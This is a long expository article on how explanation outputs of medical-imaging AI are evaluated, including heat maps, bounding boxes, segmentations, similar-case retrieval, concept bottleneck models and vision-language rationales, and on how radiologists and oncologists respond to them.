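The methods can disagree about the same network. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Grad-CAM and SHAP ranked the X-rays similarly (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), but LIME agreed only weakly with either (0.06 to 0.45). *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists against settling such a disagreement by choosing the map that confirms what they already thought.

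### How researchers test heat maps

Researchers test whether a heat map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used, usually by altering the model or the image. They also test localisation, which is whether the map marks the place where a radiologist sees the disease. If a model relies on a chest drain instead of the disease, a faithful map should highlight the drain and therefore fail the localisation test.

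Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness by comparing it with occlusion on 2,510 photographs. The two methods' rankings of image regions had an average correlation of 0.254, which was higher than for the older methods but still weak.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a more basic test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, until nothing it had learned remained. A faithful map should change completely. Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several layers, even though the map's values had changed. People who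 judged that map by eye could easily have mistaken it for an explanation of a working network.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. They argue that a map can't explain how a CT scan relates to its diagnosis if the map stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses. Grad-CAM passed this test too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results depend on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when each image contains two objects and only one determines the label. Even a clear pass shows only that the map depends on the model, not that it marks the right features.

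In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied stricter criteria to eight methods on chest X-rays with a collapsed lung or pneumonia. Besides localisation and the random-weights test, they checked repeatability (whether retraining the same network gives similar maps) and reproducibility (whether a different network design does). All eight methods failed at least one criterion, and most were less repeatable and reproducible than networks trained specifically to locate disease. If repeatability is poor, a software update could move the bright patch on the same X-ray without changing the diagnosis.

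In 2022, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten common chest X-ray findings. The maps consistently located disease less well than the radiologists did, according to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*. Grad-CAM was the best of the seven, according to the summary of the study in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. Rajpurkar concluded that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

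### Tests on current models

Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison using the 2022 study's X-rays and radiologist outlines. They tested DenseNet-121, an established convolutional network, and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and calculates how the patches relate. A map counted as a hit if its brightest point fell inside the outline of the disease. On 520 findings, the hit rate was 57.5% for DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps, 38.1% for the transformer's and 88.8% for radiologists. Grad-CAM suits transformers poorly, so the transformer's low score may be due more to Grad-CAM than to the model.

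Results for breast X-rays look no better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which Grad-CAM and two variants had hit rates of 30% to 41%. The rates barely rose when the researchers counted only cancers the model had correctly identified.

*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a Thai chest X-ray system. The system's heat maps located 77.9% of lesions in 4,549 cases that radiologists had marked, with about 0.6 false locations per image. The rate was 89% for lung opacities, which are often large, but 64% for collapsed lungs, where the visible sign may be a thin strip at the edge of the chest. So heat maps can be quite good at showing where a real lesion is, at least for some diseases.

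#### Whether the map reveals a false flag

A clinician deciding whether to reject a flag doesn't yet know if there is a lesion to locate, so Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heat maps distinguish correct flags from false ones. They trained both models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false, depending on the model and site.

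Each map's concentration on the chest is the share of its attribution inside the chest region divided by the share of the image that the region occupies. An evenly spread map would have a value of 1. DenseNet's maps typically had values of about 1.6, for both correct and false flags. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct flag had a higher value than a randomly chosen false flag, both on this measure and on how far the model's score exceeded its threshold. A measure that couldn't distinguish correct flags from false ones would give 50%.

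| Test site (DenseNet-121) | Map more concentrated on the chest | Score further above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, where it was trained | 48% | 65% |
| Stanford | 49% | 61% |
| Hanoi | 62% | 69% |

The map gave no useful information at the first two sites. In Hanoi it gave some, but less than the score did, and most of the map's advantage there probably came from the mix of diseases. For a single disease, the typical figure in Hanoi was 53%. Keeping the half of Hanoi flags with the highest scores relative to the threshold cut the share of false flags from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps cut it only to 50%.

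This test is fairly crude. A map centred on the wrong lung would still count as well placed, and no radiologist looked at the maps, so a careful reader might notice something the measure missed. Still, Chapagai and colleagues offer a persuasive explanation. A confident false flag arises because the network found strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag.

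#### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in text. Software often shows their attention as a heat map. Attention is a set of internal weights that determine how much information the model takes from each part of its input at a given step.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether these maps show which parts of an image affect the model's answer. They divided each chest X-ray into 256 patches, hid one patch at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. In MedGemma, a medical model from Google, patches with more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less (a correlation of −0.098). On a second set of X-rays, the correlation was slightly positive (0.061). Both values are so close to zero that the heat map gives almost no indication of which patches mattered.

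Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received only the text. Its answers hardly depended on the X-ray, so a heat map over the image can't explain them.

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran some of the same tests on Grad-CAM maps from two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, and the maps did better than chance. This suggests the tests can detect a working map. But the brightest point of DenseNet's map fell inside the radiologist's outline in only 37.5% of cases, no better than the best maps from the vision-language models.

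In a study reported in October 2026, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared heat maps from four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma and two versions of LLaVA) with regions that radiologists had marked. They also built simple templates showing where each disease lies on average, according to a Russian-language news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026). On typical cases, the models' maps were no more accurate than the templates. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma used the individual image to locate disease only when the disease was in an unusual place.

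Templates are a useful comparison because many chest diseases tend to appear in particular places. Fluid around the lungs, for example, collects at the bottom when a patient stands, so a map that always highlighted the bottom of the lungs would score well for fluid without using the image. The same caution applies to ordinary classifiers. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, DenseNet's maps hit 96% of enlarged hearts at the NIH, but the heart is large and always in roughly the same place. The maps hit only 5% of cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lung lining) in Hanoi.

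The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports that removing diagnostic information made the models' localisation worse. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. If so, a false diagnosis of fluid could produce a bright patch where a radiologist would expect fluid.

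Two radiologists also judged the maps in a study of 124 cases and rated MedGemma's above MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the marked regions. The researchers suggest that a broader patch may be more useful to a radiologist who wants to see how far a disease extends. An overlap score therefore doesn't necessarily measure what radiologists find helpful.

### Four combinations of label and region

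A flag may be right or wrong, and its heat map may highlight either the region a radiologist would examine to check it or a different region. The table uses a collapsed-lung detector as an example and assumes the map is faithful.

| | Map highlights the relevant region | Map highlights somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Flag is right | The lung has collapsed, and the map highlights its edge. There is no error to expose. | The lung has collapsed, but the map highlights the chest drain. The map can expose a shortcut. |
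| Flag is wrong | The lung is normal, and the map highlights a skin fold that looks like its edge. The map doesn't expose the error. | The lung has re-expanded, and the map highlights a drain still in place. The map can expose the error. |

When a model correctly flags a collapsed lung but its activation map highlights the chest drain, the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the disease without being part of it. This matters to the developer because the model may miss untreated collapsed lungs, and those patients most need the alert. But a radiologist who rejected this patient's flag because of the map would be discarding a correct finding.

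A skin fold is a much harder case. The map draws the radiologist's eye to a line that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. To reject the flag, the radiologist has to notice blood vessels continuing beyond the line, which are the kind of evidence that Grad-CAM removes when it zeroes the negative cells. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that hospital teams testing a tool before use can also mistake a plausible heat map for a sign that the prediction is correct.

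A map is most useful at the bedside when the flag is wrong and the bright patch is clearly in the wrong place, as with the drain left in a re-expanded lung. How often this happens depends on the model. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, about half or more of DenseNet's flags were false, but fewer than 3% of all its flags had maps less concentrated on the chest than an even spread. Some other maps must have highlighted the wrong part of the chest, so 3% understates how often the maps were wrong. For *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), an expert graded 116 heat maps from a different model and found that 31 (27%) missed the disease entirely, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other devices.

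Real maps are also less clear-cut than the table. A chest drain often lies in the same space as the air around the lung, so with cells 50 mm wide, a bright patch may cover both. An odd-looking map may also be unfaithful, highlighting the wrong region when the model used the right one. At Stanford, DenseNet's map peaked inside the radiologist's outline for 69% of the marked findings it flagged. A radiologist who rejected every flag whose map peaked elsewhere would have dismissed 31% of these correct flags.

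The four combinations don't cover diseases that the tool misses, because a tool normally displays a heat map only when it flags something. When Chapagai and colleagues moved DenseNet from the NIH to Stanford without changing its thresholds, its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs (oedema) fell from 42% to under 1%, so radiologists at Stanford would have had almost no oedema heat maps to inspect. The researchers could compute maps for unflagged X-rays, and the maps of missed findings tended to be more concentrated than those of true negatives. But the scores for these missed findings were already close to the threshold, so the maps trained at the NIH added little.

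### How developers use maps to find shortcuts

Heat maps are easier to justify as a tool for developers. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses in photographs from an image search. It did well on further search results but got only 82% right on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender as a shortcut. The researchers checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they increased the share of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the total number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

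The maps didn't have to be right about every photograph for this to work. A developer can look through hundreds of maps for a recurring pattern, form a suspicion and test it by changing the data, whereas a radiologist has only the map for the patient being examined. If a chest X-ray model's maps keep highlighting drains, its developers can check whether the model relies on them by measuring how well it detects collapsed lungs in patients without drains. The result would be useful even if the suspicion proved wrong.

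Developers can also use maps mainly to reassure themselves. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven attribution methods to its chest X-ray classifier and concluded that the predictions rested on relevant anatomy rather than quirks of the dataset. But it applied them to X-rays that showed the finding being predicted. Maps of false alarms would have been a harder test, because a model that uses a drain or pacemaker as a shortcut raises false alarms when the device is present and the disease is not.

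Activation maps can miss some shortcuts because they aren't confined to one part of the image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes mammography models that learned the look of one manufacturer's images and performed worse on other machines, and pneumonia and COVID-19 models that relied on signs that an X-ray came from a portable machine, which staff often use for patients too ill to move. Differences in contrast or texture can affect the whole image, and a heat map might still be brightest over the lungs even when the model relies on those differences. Developers are more likely to catch these shortcuts by comparing the model's accuracy across scanners and hospitals.

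## Bounding boxes, segmentations and measurements

A bounding box is a rectangle around a suspected finding, and a segmentation is a pixel-by-pixel outline of a lesion or organ. A network learns to draw both from experts' examples, whereas a heat map is calculated from a network that has already learned to label images. Because boxes and segmentations are outputs of the network, a radiologist can compare them with the scan and may find them wrong.

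### How a network learns to draw

To train a detector for lung nodules, radiologists draw a rectangle around every nodule in a large set of X-rays. The software stores each rectangle as four numbers, such as the two coordinates of its centre, its width and its height. A typical detector calculates a score for the presence of a nodule and four numbers for a box at each of many candidate positions on an image. Training adjusts the network until its scores and boxes closely match the radiologists' annotations. On a new X-ray, the detector often proposes several overlapping boxes for the same nodule. The software keeps the one with the highest score, removes those that overlap it heavily and hides any box that scores below a threshold.

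A segmentation network instead gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to belong to the structure. The outline is the border of the region above a cut-off, usually 0.5. On CT and MRI scans, the network does this for voxels, which are pixels with depth. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*, trained two such networks on MRI scans of 434 men with prostate cancer. The training outlines of the prostate and rectum came from the men's actual treatment plans at a Swedish hospital. A network trained this way also learns local habits, so if a hospital's doctors tend to draw the prostate slightly too large, the network will probably do the same wherever it is used.

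Training rewards the network for matching the expert's drawing by whatever means. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) examined networks that outline parts of a fetus on ultrasound images. Clinical images often carry text and calipers, the small markers that staff place to measure a structure. When the researchers added these to a frozen image, the predicted outline shifted because the networks had partly learned to follow the markers.

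An accurate outline doesn't show that the network used the anatomy. Similarly, a detector that relied on chest drains could still draw its box around the collapsed lung.

### How closely two outlines agree

Researchers usually compare a network's drawing with an expert's using one of two measures of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two drawings share divided by the total area they cover. The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. With *A* and *B* for the two regions:

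IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

Suppose a radiologist draws a box of 40 by 40 pixels around a nodule, and the detector draws an equal box 20 pixels to the right. Each box covers 1,600 pixels, and they share 20 × 40 = 800. Together they cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 800 = 2,400 pixels, so the IoU is 800/2,400, or 0.33. The Dice coefficient is (2 × 800)/(1,600 + 1,600), or 0.50. Dice is higher than IoU unless both are 0 or 1, so a reader comparing two products has to check which measure each developer reports.

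Developers often count a box as correct only if its IoU with the expert's box is at least 0.5. By that rule the box above is a miss, though a radiologist who looked at the box would probably notice the nodule.

The same error also lowers the overlap score more for a small lesion than for a large one. Shifting a 40-pixel box by 2 pixels gives an IoU of 0.90, while shifting an 8-pixel box by 2 pixels gives 0.60. A large structure can score highly despite a serious local error. If an outline covers a square tumour of 100 by 100 pixels except for a 10 by 10 corner, its Dice coefficient is 0.995. At 1 mm per pixel, a square centimetre of tumour lies outside the outline. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy*, a review, warns against judging an outline clinically acceptable from Dice alone.

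### From an outline to a measurement

Once software has an outline, it can calculate a diameter or volume. A small error in diameter becomes a larger percentage error in volume. The volume of a sphere is π*d*³/6, so a nodule 8 mm across has a volume of 268 mm³ and one 9 mm across has a volume of 382 mm³. Measuring the smaller nodule as 9 mm would overstate its volume by 42%.

The outline only has to lie 0.5 mm too far out on each side to cause that error. On a CT image with 512 pixels across 350 mm, a pixel is 0.68 mm wide, so the outline would be off by less than one pixel and would look fine on the screen.

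The error matters most when a doctor compares two scans, because fast growth is a warning sign of cancer. Suppose the software measures a nodule correctly at 8 mm, then measures the same unchanged nodule at 9 mm three months later. The nodule seems to be growing fast enough to double in volume in about 177 days. If the software had overstated the diameter by the same percentage both times, the errors would have cancelled and the nodule would have appeared stable. For follow-up, a consistent tool can therefore be more useful than one that is right on average but varies from scan to scan. Comparing a measurement from one product with an earlier one from another is also risky.

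### What a radiologist can do with each form

| Form | What the radiologist can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | Go to the place and judge whether there is a lesion | Whether the lesion is disease, and what the tool missed elsewhere |
| Segmentation | Follow the edge through the slices and redraw it | Whether the tissue inside is diseased, and whether disease extends beyond the visible edge |
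| Measurement | Compare it with an earlier scan or a manual measurement | Whether the outline behind it is right, and whether a change is growth or measurement error |

A precise outline can make a finding look more certain than it is. Software can outline a harmless scar as neatly as a cancer, and report its volume to as many decimal places. Like heat maps, boxes, segmentations and measurements don't help with a lesion the tool missed.

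### How boxes change where radiologists look

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, recorded the eye movements of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. Each participant read all the X-rays with bounding boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The participants believed the boxes came from an AI tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, but the researchers had arranged the boxes to produce those figures. Correct boxes came from experts' annotations, and a radiologist placed the false ones on structures often mistaken for nodules, such as overlapping ribs and nipple shadows.

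When the box was correct, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also viewed 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the lesion fast and then verifying it thoroughly. They contrast this with a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which AI support also made readers look longer at lesions but made them look at less of the breast.

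The extra time and wider search may not be due to the boxes. Every radiologist saw the boxes in the first session, so practice may have made them quicker in the second. An appendix lists the reading times under the opposite sessions, which is probably a labelling mistake but is another reason to wait for a larger study before relying on the direction of the effect.

The eye-movement results cover only X-rays with correct boxes, but the radiologists' answers are available for the others too. The table shows how many X-rays each radiologist got right, first without the boxes and then with them. It leaves out 12 X-rays that had both a missed nodule and a false box elsewhere.

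| X-rays | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule with a correct box (96) | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Nodule with no box (12) | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| No nodule, false box (12) | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |
| No nodule, no box (48) | 45 → 35 | 31 → 47 | 46 → 42 |

Radiologist 2 appears to have followed the display almost every time, reading nearly all the X-rays correctly when the display was correct but only 4 of 24 when it was wrong. This radiologist was also the fastest, typically spending about 5 seconds on an X-ray with a correct box, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for the other two.

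Yet across the 168 X-rays in the table, Radiologist 2 improved from 125 correct answers to 146, the best total of the three. Copying a tool that is right four times out of five can produce a good score, but it removes the check that the radiologist is there to provide. The other two mostly resisted the false boxes but raised more false alarms on normal X-rays without a box, perhaps because they were searching harder for nodules or had not yet settled into the task. The study shows that radiologists can respond to boxes very differently, but with three readers and 12 X-rays in each error group, it cannot show how common each response is.

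### How clinicians correct AI outlines

Radiotherapy provides better evidence on editing, because every patient needs a finished outline, which researchers can compare with the one the AI drew. Before treatment, staff mark the boundaries of nearby organs on up to a hundred CT slices so that the beams can avoid them. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* explains that several professions do this work, but the oncologist has to approve every outline. Doctors also outline the clinical target volume, which is the tumour plus surrounding tissue that may contain cancer cells too few to see.

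AI makes outlining organs much faster, but checking and correcting its outlines reduces the time saved. In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk in Head and Neck*, outlining ten organs by hand took an average of 21.2 minutes. The software took 20 seconds, but checking and correcting its work brought the total to 9.25 minutes. In *Impact of deep learning on CT-based organ-at-risk delineation for flank irradiation*, twelve children's cancer specialists completed 122 organ outlines by hand in one session and 254 in another by revising the AI's outlines.

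Clinicians often change automatic outlines very little. *BAT-RM* (2026), a study by the developers of a tool for cervical cancer, found that junior doctors edited an average of 1.7 slices per patient, senior doctors 0.9 and experts 0.4. So few edits could mean that the outlines were excellent or that the doctors didn't look closely. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) points out that an automatic outline looks complete and plausible when the doctor first sees it, which may encourage automation bias.

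#### More agreement, less accuracy

*Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies in which clinicians edited automatic outlines. In nearly all the studies, clinicians agreed with one another more after editing the software's outlines than when they drew their own. But people who start from the same wrong outline can agree on a wrong answer, and only one of the 25 studies explicitly assessed automation bias.

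That study was Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues' *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (2025). Two experienced oncologists drew outlines on prostate patients' scans by hand and, two months later, edited outlines from a commercial AI tool. Three experts then agreed on a reference outline for each patient. The table shows average Dice coefficients. Where it gives two values, there is one for each oncologist.

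| Comparison | Prostate target | Bladder |
|---|---|---|
| One oncologist with the other, by hand | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| One oncologist with the other, after editing AI outlines | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Unedited AI outline with the reference | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Hand-drawn outlines with the reference | 0.85 and 0.83 | 0.93 and 0.91 |
| Edited AI outlines with the reference | 0.81 and 0.80 | 0.94 and 0.94 |

When the two oncologists edited the AI's outline of the prostate target, their results were closer to each other but further from the reference than the outlines they drew by hand. They improved the AI's outline but stopped editing too early. For the bladder, which has a much clearer edge, the edited outlines were slightly better than the hand-drawn ones.

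Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have knowingly accepted outlines that were good enough, which would be a sensible use of their time rather than automation bias. In support, they found that new treatment plans based on the edited outlines met the hospital's dose criteria. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each plan seems to have been judged against the outline it was built on, so a plan could meet the criteria even if its outline was wrong. The argument is more convincing for nearby organs, where *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* found no difference in dose between plans based on edited and unedited outlines.

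#### How much of an error survives

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, tested more directly whether doctors fully correct a bad outline. The bladder changes shape as it fills, so for some patients staff take a new scan at each session. Software then uses AI-drawn outlines of the bladder and rectum to guide the transfer of the target outline from an earlier scan. A doctor corrects the transferred outline.

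The researchers picked 13 places on the target's surface where two transfer algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm. They worked out the true position of the edge from nearby landmarks such as the pubic bone. Thirteen doctors then corrected both versions without knowing which algorithm had produced them, giving 169 pairs.

The doctors didn't fully correct the outlines, so the starting point affected the result. In 151 pairs (89%), the version that started further from the true edge was still further away after correction. On average, about 70% of the original distance remained, ranging from 43% for the most effective doctor to all of it for the least effective. Doctors with more than two years' experience of outlining did somewhat better than those with less.

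The doctors moved the worse version further in 119 of the 169 pairs, so they had noticed something, but they didn't move it far enough. This differs from accepting a wrong flag, which is a yes-or-no decision, because a clinician editing an output can reject part of it and still keep most of its error.

These figures probably overstate the problem in routine work, because the researchers chose places with large disagreements and a target whose border doesn't always follow a visible edge. The errors also came from software that transferred the outline between scans, not from a network that drew a new one. Guberina and colleagues still recommend allowing for uncorrected errors when setting the safety margin around the target.

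#### Showing where the network is unsure

Rogowski and colleagues tried to direct doctors' attention to the doubtful parts of an outline. They trained ten versions of each network on different portions of the data and coloured each voxel by how much the versions disagreed. Four oncologists edited outlines for 35 patients, first without this uncertainty map and then, at least four weeks later, with it.

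The largest change was in the areas where the networks agreed. There, the oncologists edited half as many voxels of the prostate target as before, although the researchers had expected the map to draw them to the uncertain areas. Three of the four oncologists also worked 14% to 33% faster, and the fourth reported no change.

Leaving those areas alone saves time if the networks outlined them correctly. But all ten versions were trained on outlines from the same hospital, so they could agree on a wrong outline. The study had no independent reference outline to show whether the skipped edits were needed. Because the map always came second, some of the time saved may be due to practice.

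### When the expert annotation is in doubt

Training, overlap scores and most editing studies all depend on someone's judgment of the right answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much scoring can change when researchers replace one set of expert judgments with another. The participants were 51 Hungarian high-school students, and the AI gave yes-or-no answers with a heat map, so the study provides little evidence about how clinicians use boxes or outlines.

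The students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with the AI and once without, in random order and 28 days apart. The AI was trained on labels from a public image collection, and the students' answers were scored against labels from the same collection. The students were correct 60.4% of the time without the AI and 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain.

A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the X-rays without seeing those labels. They graded 23 of the 50 as too uncertain to count as either healthy or diseased. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it. In the main analysis, that difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 uncertain X-rays, where the AI had steered students towards the collection's labels.

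The new panel wasn't necessarily right either. Before discussing the cases, its members agreed on the exact grade only slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Outlines can have the same problem when experts disagree about the edge of a tumour. A network trained on one hospital's outlines may score well against that hospital's doctors partly because it has learned to draw the edge where they do.

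## Similar cases, named image features, written explanations and confidence scores

A bounding box shows a radiologist where a tool has found a nodule, but not why the tool rates it as suspicious. Some tools therefore display similar images from other patients, score features that radiologists already use, write a report or attach a confidence score.

### Similar cases from an archive

A retrieval tool shows the radiologist past cases that resemble the current one. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, often the values it holds just before it calculates the final score. The software stores these lists for an archive of images with known diagnoses. For a new image, it calculates the distance to every stored list and displays the closest few cases. With *a* and *b* for two lists, a common measure is:

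distance = √Σᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²

Suppose a tool flags a 12 mm lung nodule as probable cancer and displays the five closest nodules in its archive. Biopsies showed that four of them were cancer. The radiologist can check whether these nodules look like the patient's, and whether each diagnosis came from a biopsy or only from a reading of the scan.

The same numbers usually determine both the score and the five matching cases, so the cases don't amount to a second opinion. If the network represents a harmless scar much as it represents a cancer, the tool will flag the scar and also retrieve cancers as matches. The software displays the five closest cases even when none is close, and the match may depend more on the scanner or the patient's build than on the nodule. Four cancers among the five matches don't mean an 80% chance of cancer. Doctors mostly biopsy the nodules that worry them, so an archive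 of biopsied nodules contains a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic sees.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network makes such comparisons part of its own calculation. During training, it learns a set of typical image parts, called prototypes, and links each one to a patch of a real training image. For a new image, it measures how closely every patch resembles each prototype, keeps the best match for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. With *w*ₖ for the weight of prototype *k*:

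score = Σₖ *w*ₖ × (highest similarity of any patch to prototype *k*)

Suppose a network for breast masses on mammograms has two prototypes. One is a spiky edge, typical of cancer, with a weight of 2. The other is a smooth edge, with a weight of −1. A mass with a similarity of 0.9 to the spiky edge and 0.2 to the smooth edge scores 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.6. The software can show the radiologist the image patch from the patient beside the training patch it matched.

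These patch comparisons produce the score, so they are a more faithful account of the model than cases the software looks up afterwards. But the display doesn't show what the two patches have in common. A radiologist may see two spiky edges when the network has matched the brightness of the tissue around them. The radiologist has good reason to doubt the output if the patches look nothing alike, but it may still be wrong if they look alike, since some harmless masses have spiky edges too.

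### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an altered version of the patient's own image that would have led to a different output. To make one, the software searches for an image *x*′ that stays close to the original *x* but brings the model's score *f*(*x*′) close to a chosen target *t*. It does this by minimising:

distance(*x*, *x*′) + *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *t*)²

The constant *λ* sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the image unchanged. Without further limits, the smallest change that reaches the target is often a faint pattern that no radiologist could see or interpret. Developers therefore use a generative model that produces only realistic X-rays.

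Suppose a tool gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.9 for fluid around the lung. The software then produces a counterfactual, an altered version of the image that scores 0.1, in which the blurred lower corner of the lung has become sharp. Fluid collects in that corner, so the change makes medical sense. If the software had instead removed a pacemaker lead or altered the contrast of the whole image, the radiologist would suspect that the tool was using a shortcut. Counterfactuals can reveal image-wide shortcuts, such as contrast, which activation maps tend to miss.

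A counterfactual image for a false flag may be as convincing as one for a correct flag. If a detector mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, the software can erase the fold and the score will fall, even though the lung never collapsed. The generative model may also change several things at once. Patients with fluid around the lungs often have large hearts, so the software may shrink the heart when it removes the fluid. The radiologist then can't tell which change lowered the score.

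### Named features that a radiologist can correct

A concept bottleneck model first scores named image features, such as the margin of a mass, and then calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. Training it requires experts to label the features as well as the diagnosis.

Suppose a model for breast masses scores three features from 0 to 1: how spiky the margin is (*m*), how irregular the shape is (*s*) and how suspicious any calcifications, or specks of calcium, look (*c*). It combines them as follows:

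*z* = 3*m* + *s* + 2*c* − 3

score = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The second line converts the sum to a scale from 0 to 1, and the tool flags any mass that scores above 0.5. The table shows one patient's result, then the result if the radiologist corrects one feature.

| | Margin | Shape | Calcifications | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own scores | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Calcifications corrected to 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
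| Margin corrected to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

If the radiologist recognises the bright specks as deodorant on the skin and sets the calcification score to 0, the model still flags the mass. If the radiologist instead sees that the margin is smooth and only looked spiky because of overlapping tissue, correcting the margin score removes the flag. The formula also gives an exact counterfactual. With the other two features unchanged, the flag disappears once the margin score falls below about 0.27.

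Named image features are probably the best form of explanation for a clinician who wants to dispute the software's output. Each feature is a claim about the patient that the radiologist can compare with the image, and the weights show how much each claim matters. The radiologist can reject one claim and keep the rest.

A feature's score may also include information about other features, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, the network might learn during training to raise the margin score slightly in dense breasts because this improves its predictions. A score of 0.9 would then partly reflect spiky margins and partly breast density, and correcting it would remove both pieces of information. The model also can't use a sign of cancer that nobody named. If developers let some information bypass the named features to recover the lost accuracy, correcting those features no longer gives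 the radiologist full control over the result.

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians. Several of the studies linked explanations based on examples and concepts to better decisions, while attribution maps more often improved clinicians' opinions of the tool. The reviewers call this evidence "methodologically fragile".

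### Draft reports and written reasons

A vision-language model can put the same features into a sentence, such as "There is a 12 mm nodule with a spiky margin, suspicious for cancer". One part of the model converts the image into numbers, and a language model then predicts the text one short piece at a time from those numbers, the user's instructions and the text so far. Newer systems use more than one image. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts reports from current images, earlier scans and clinical context. The doctors in Singapore wanted earlier scans and clinical context, which their X-ray tool lacked.

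A concept bottleneck model calculates its diagnosis from scores for named features, such as a nodule's margin. By contrast, a model that drafts a report may write "spiky margin" simply because radiologists often use those words for suspicious nodules, and changing them to "smooth margin" might not change the diagnosis. If a user then asks for a reason, the model predicts one that fits the answer it has already given, which may be true of the patient but doesn't show how the model calculated that answer.

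Tests that hide all or part of the image show that a model's answers can depend very little on it. LLaVA-RAD, as described earlier, almost always gave the same answer without the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan also report on versions of MedGemma given extra training that made their answers more consistent when a user reworded a question. The most heavily trained version gave the same answer without the image up to 77.9% of the time. Some agreement would occur by chance because these were yes-or-no questions, but a model's answers may be consistent because it relies less on the image.

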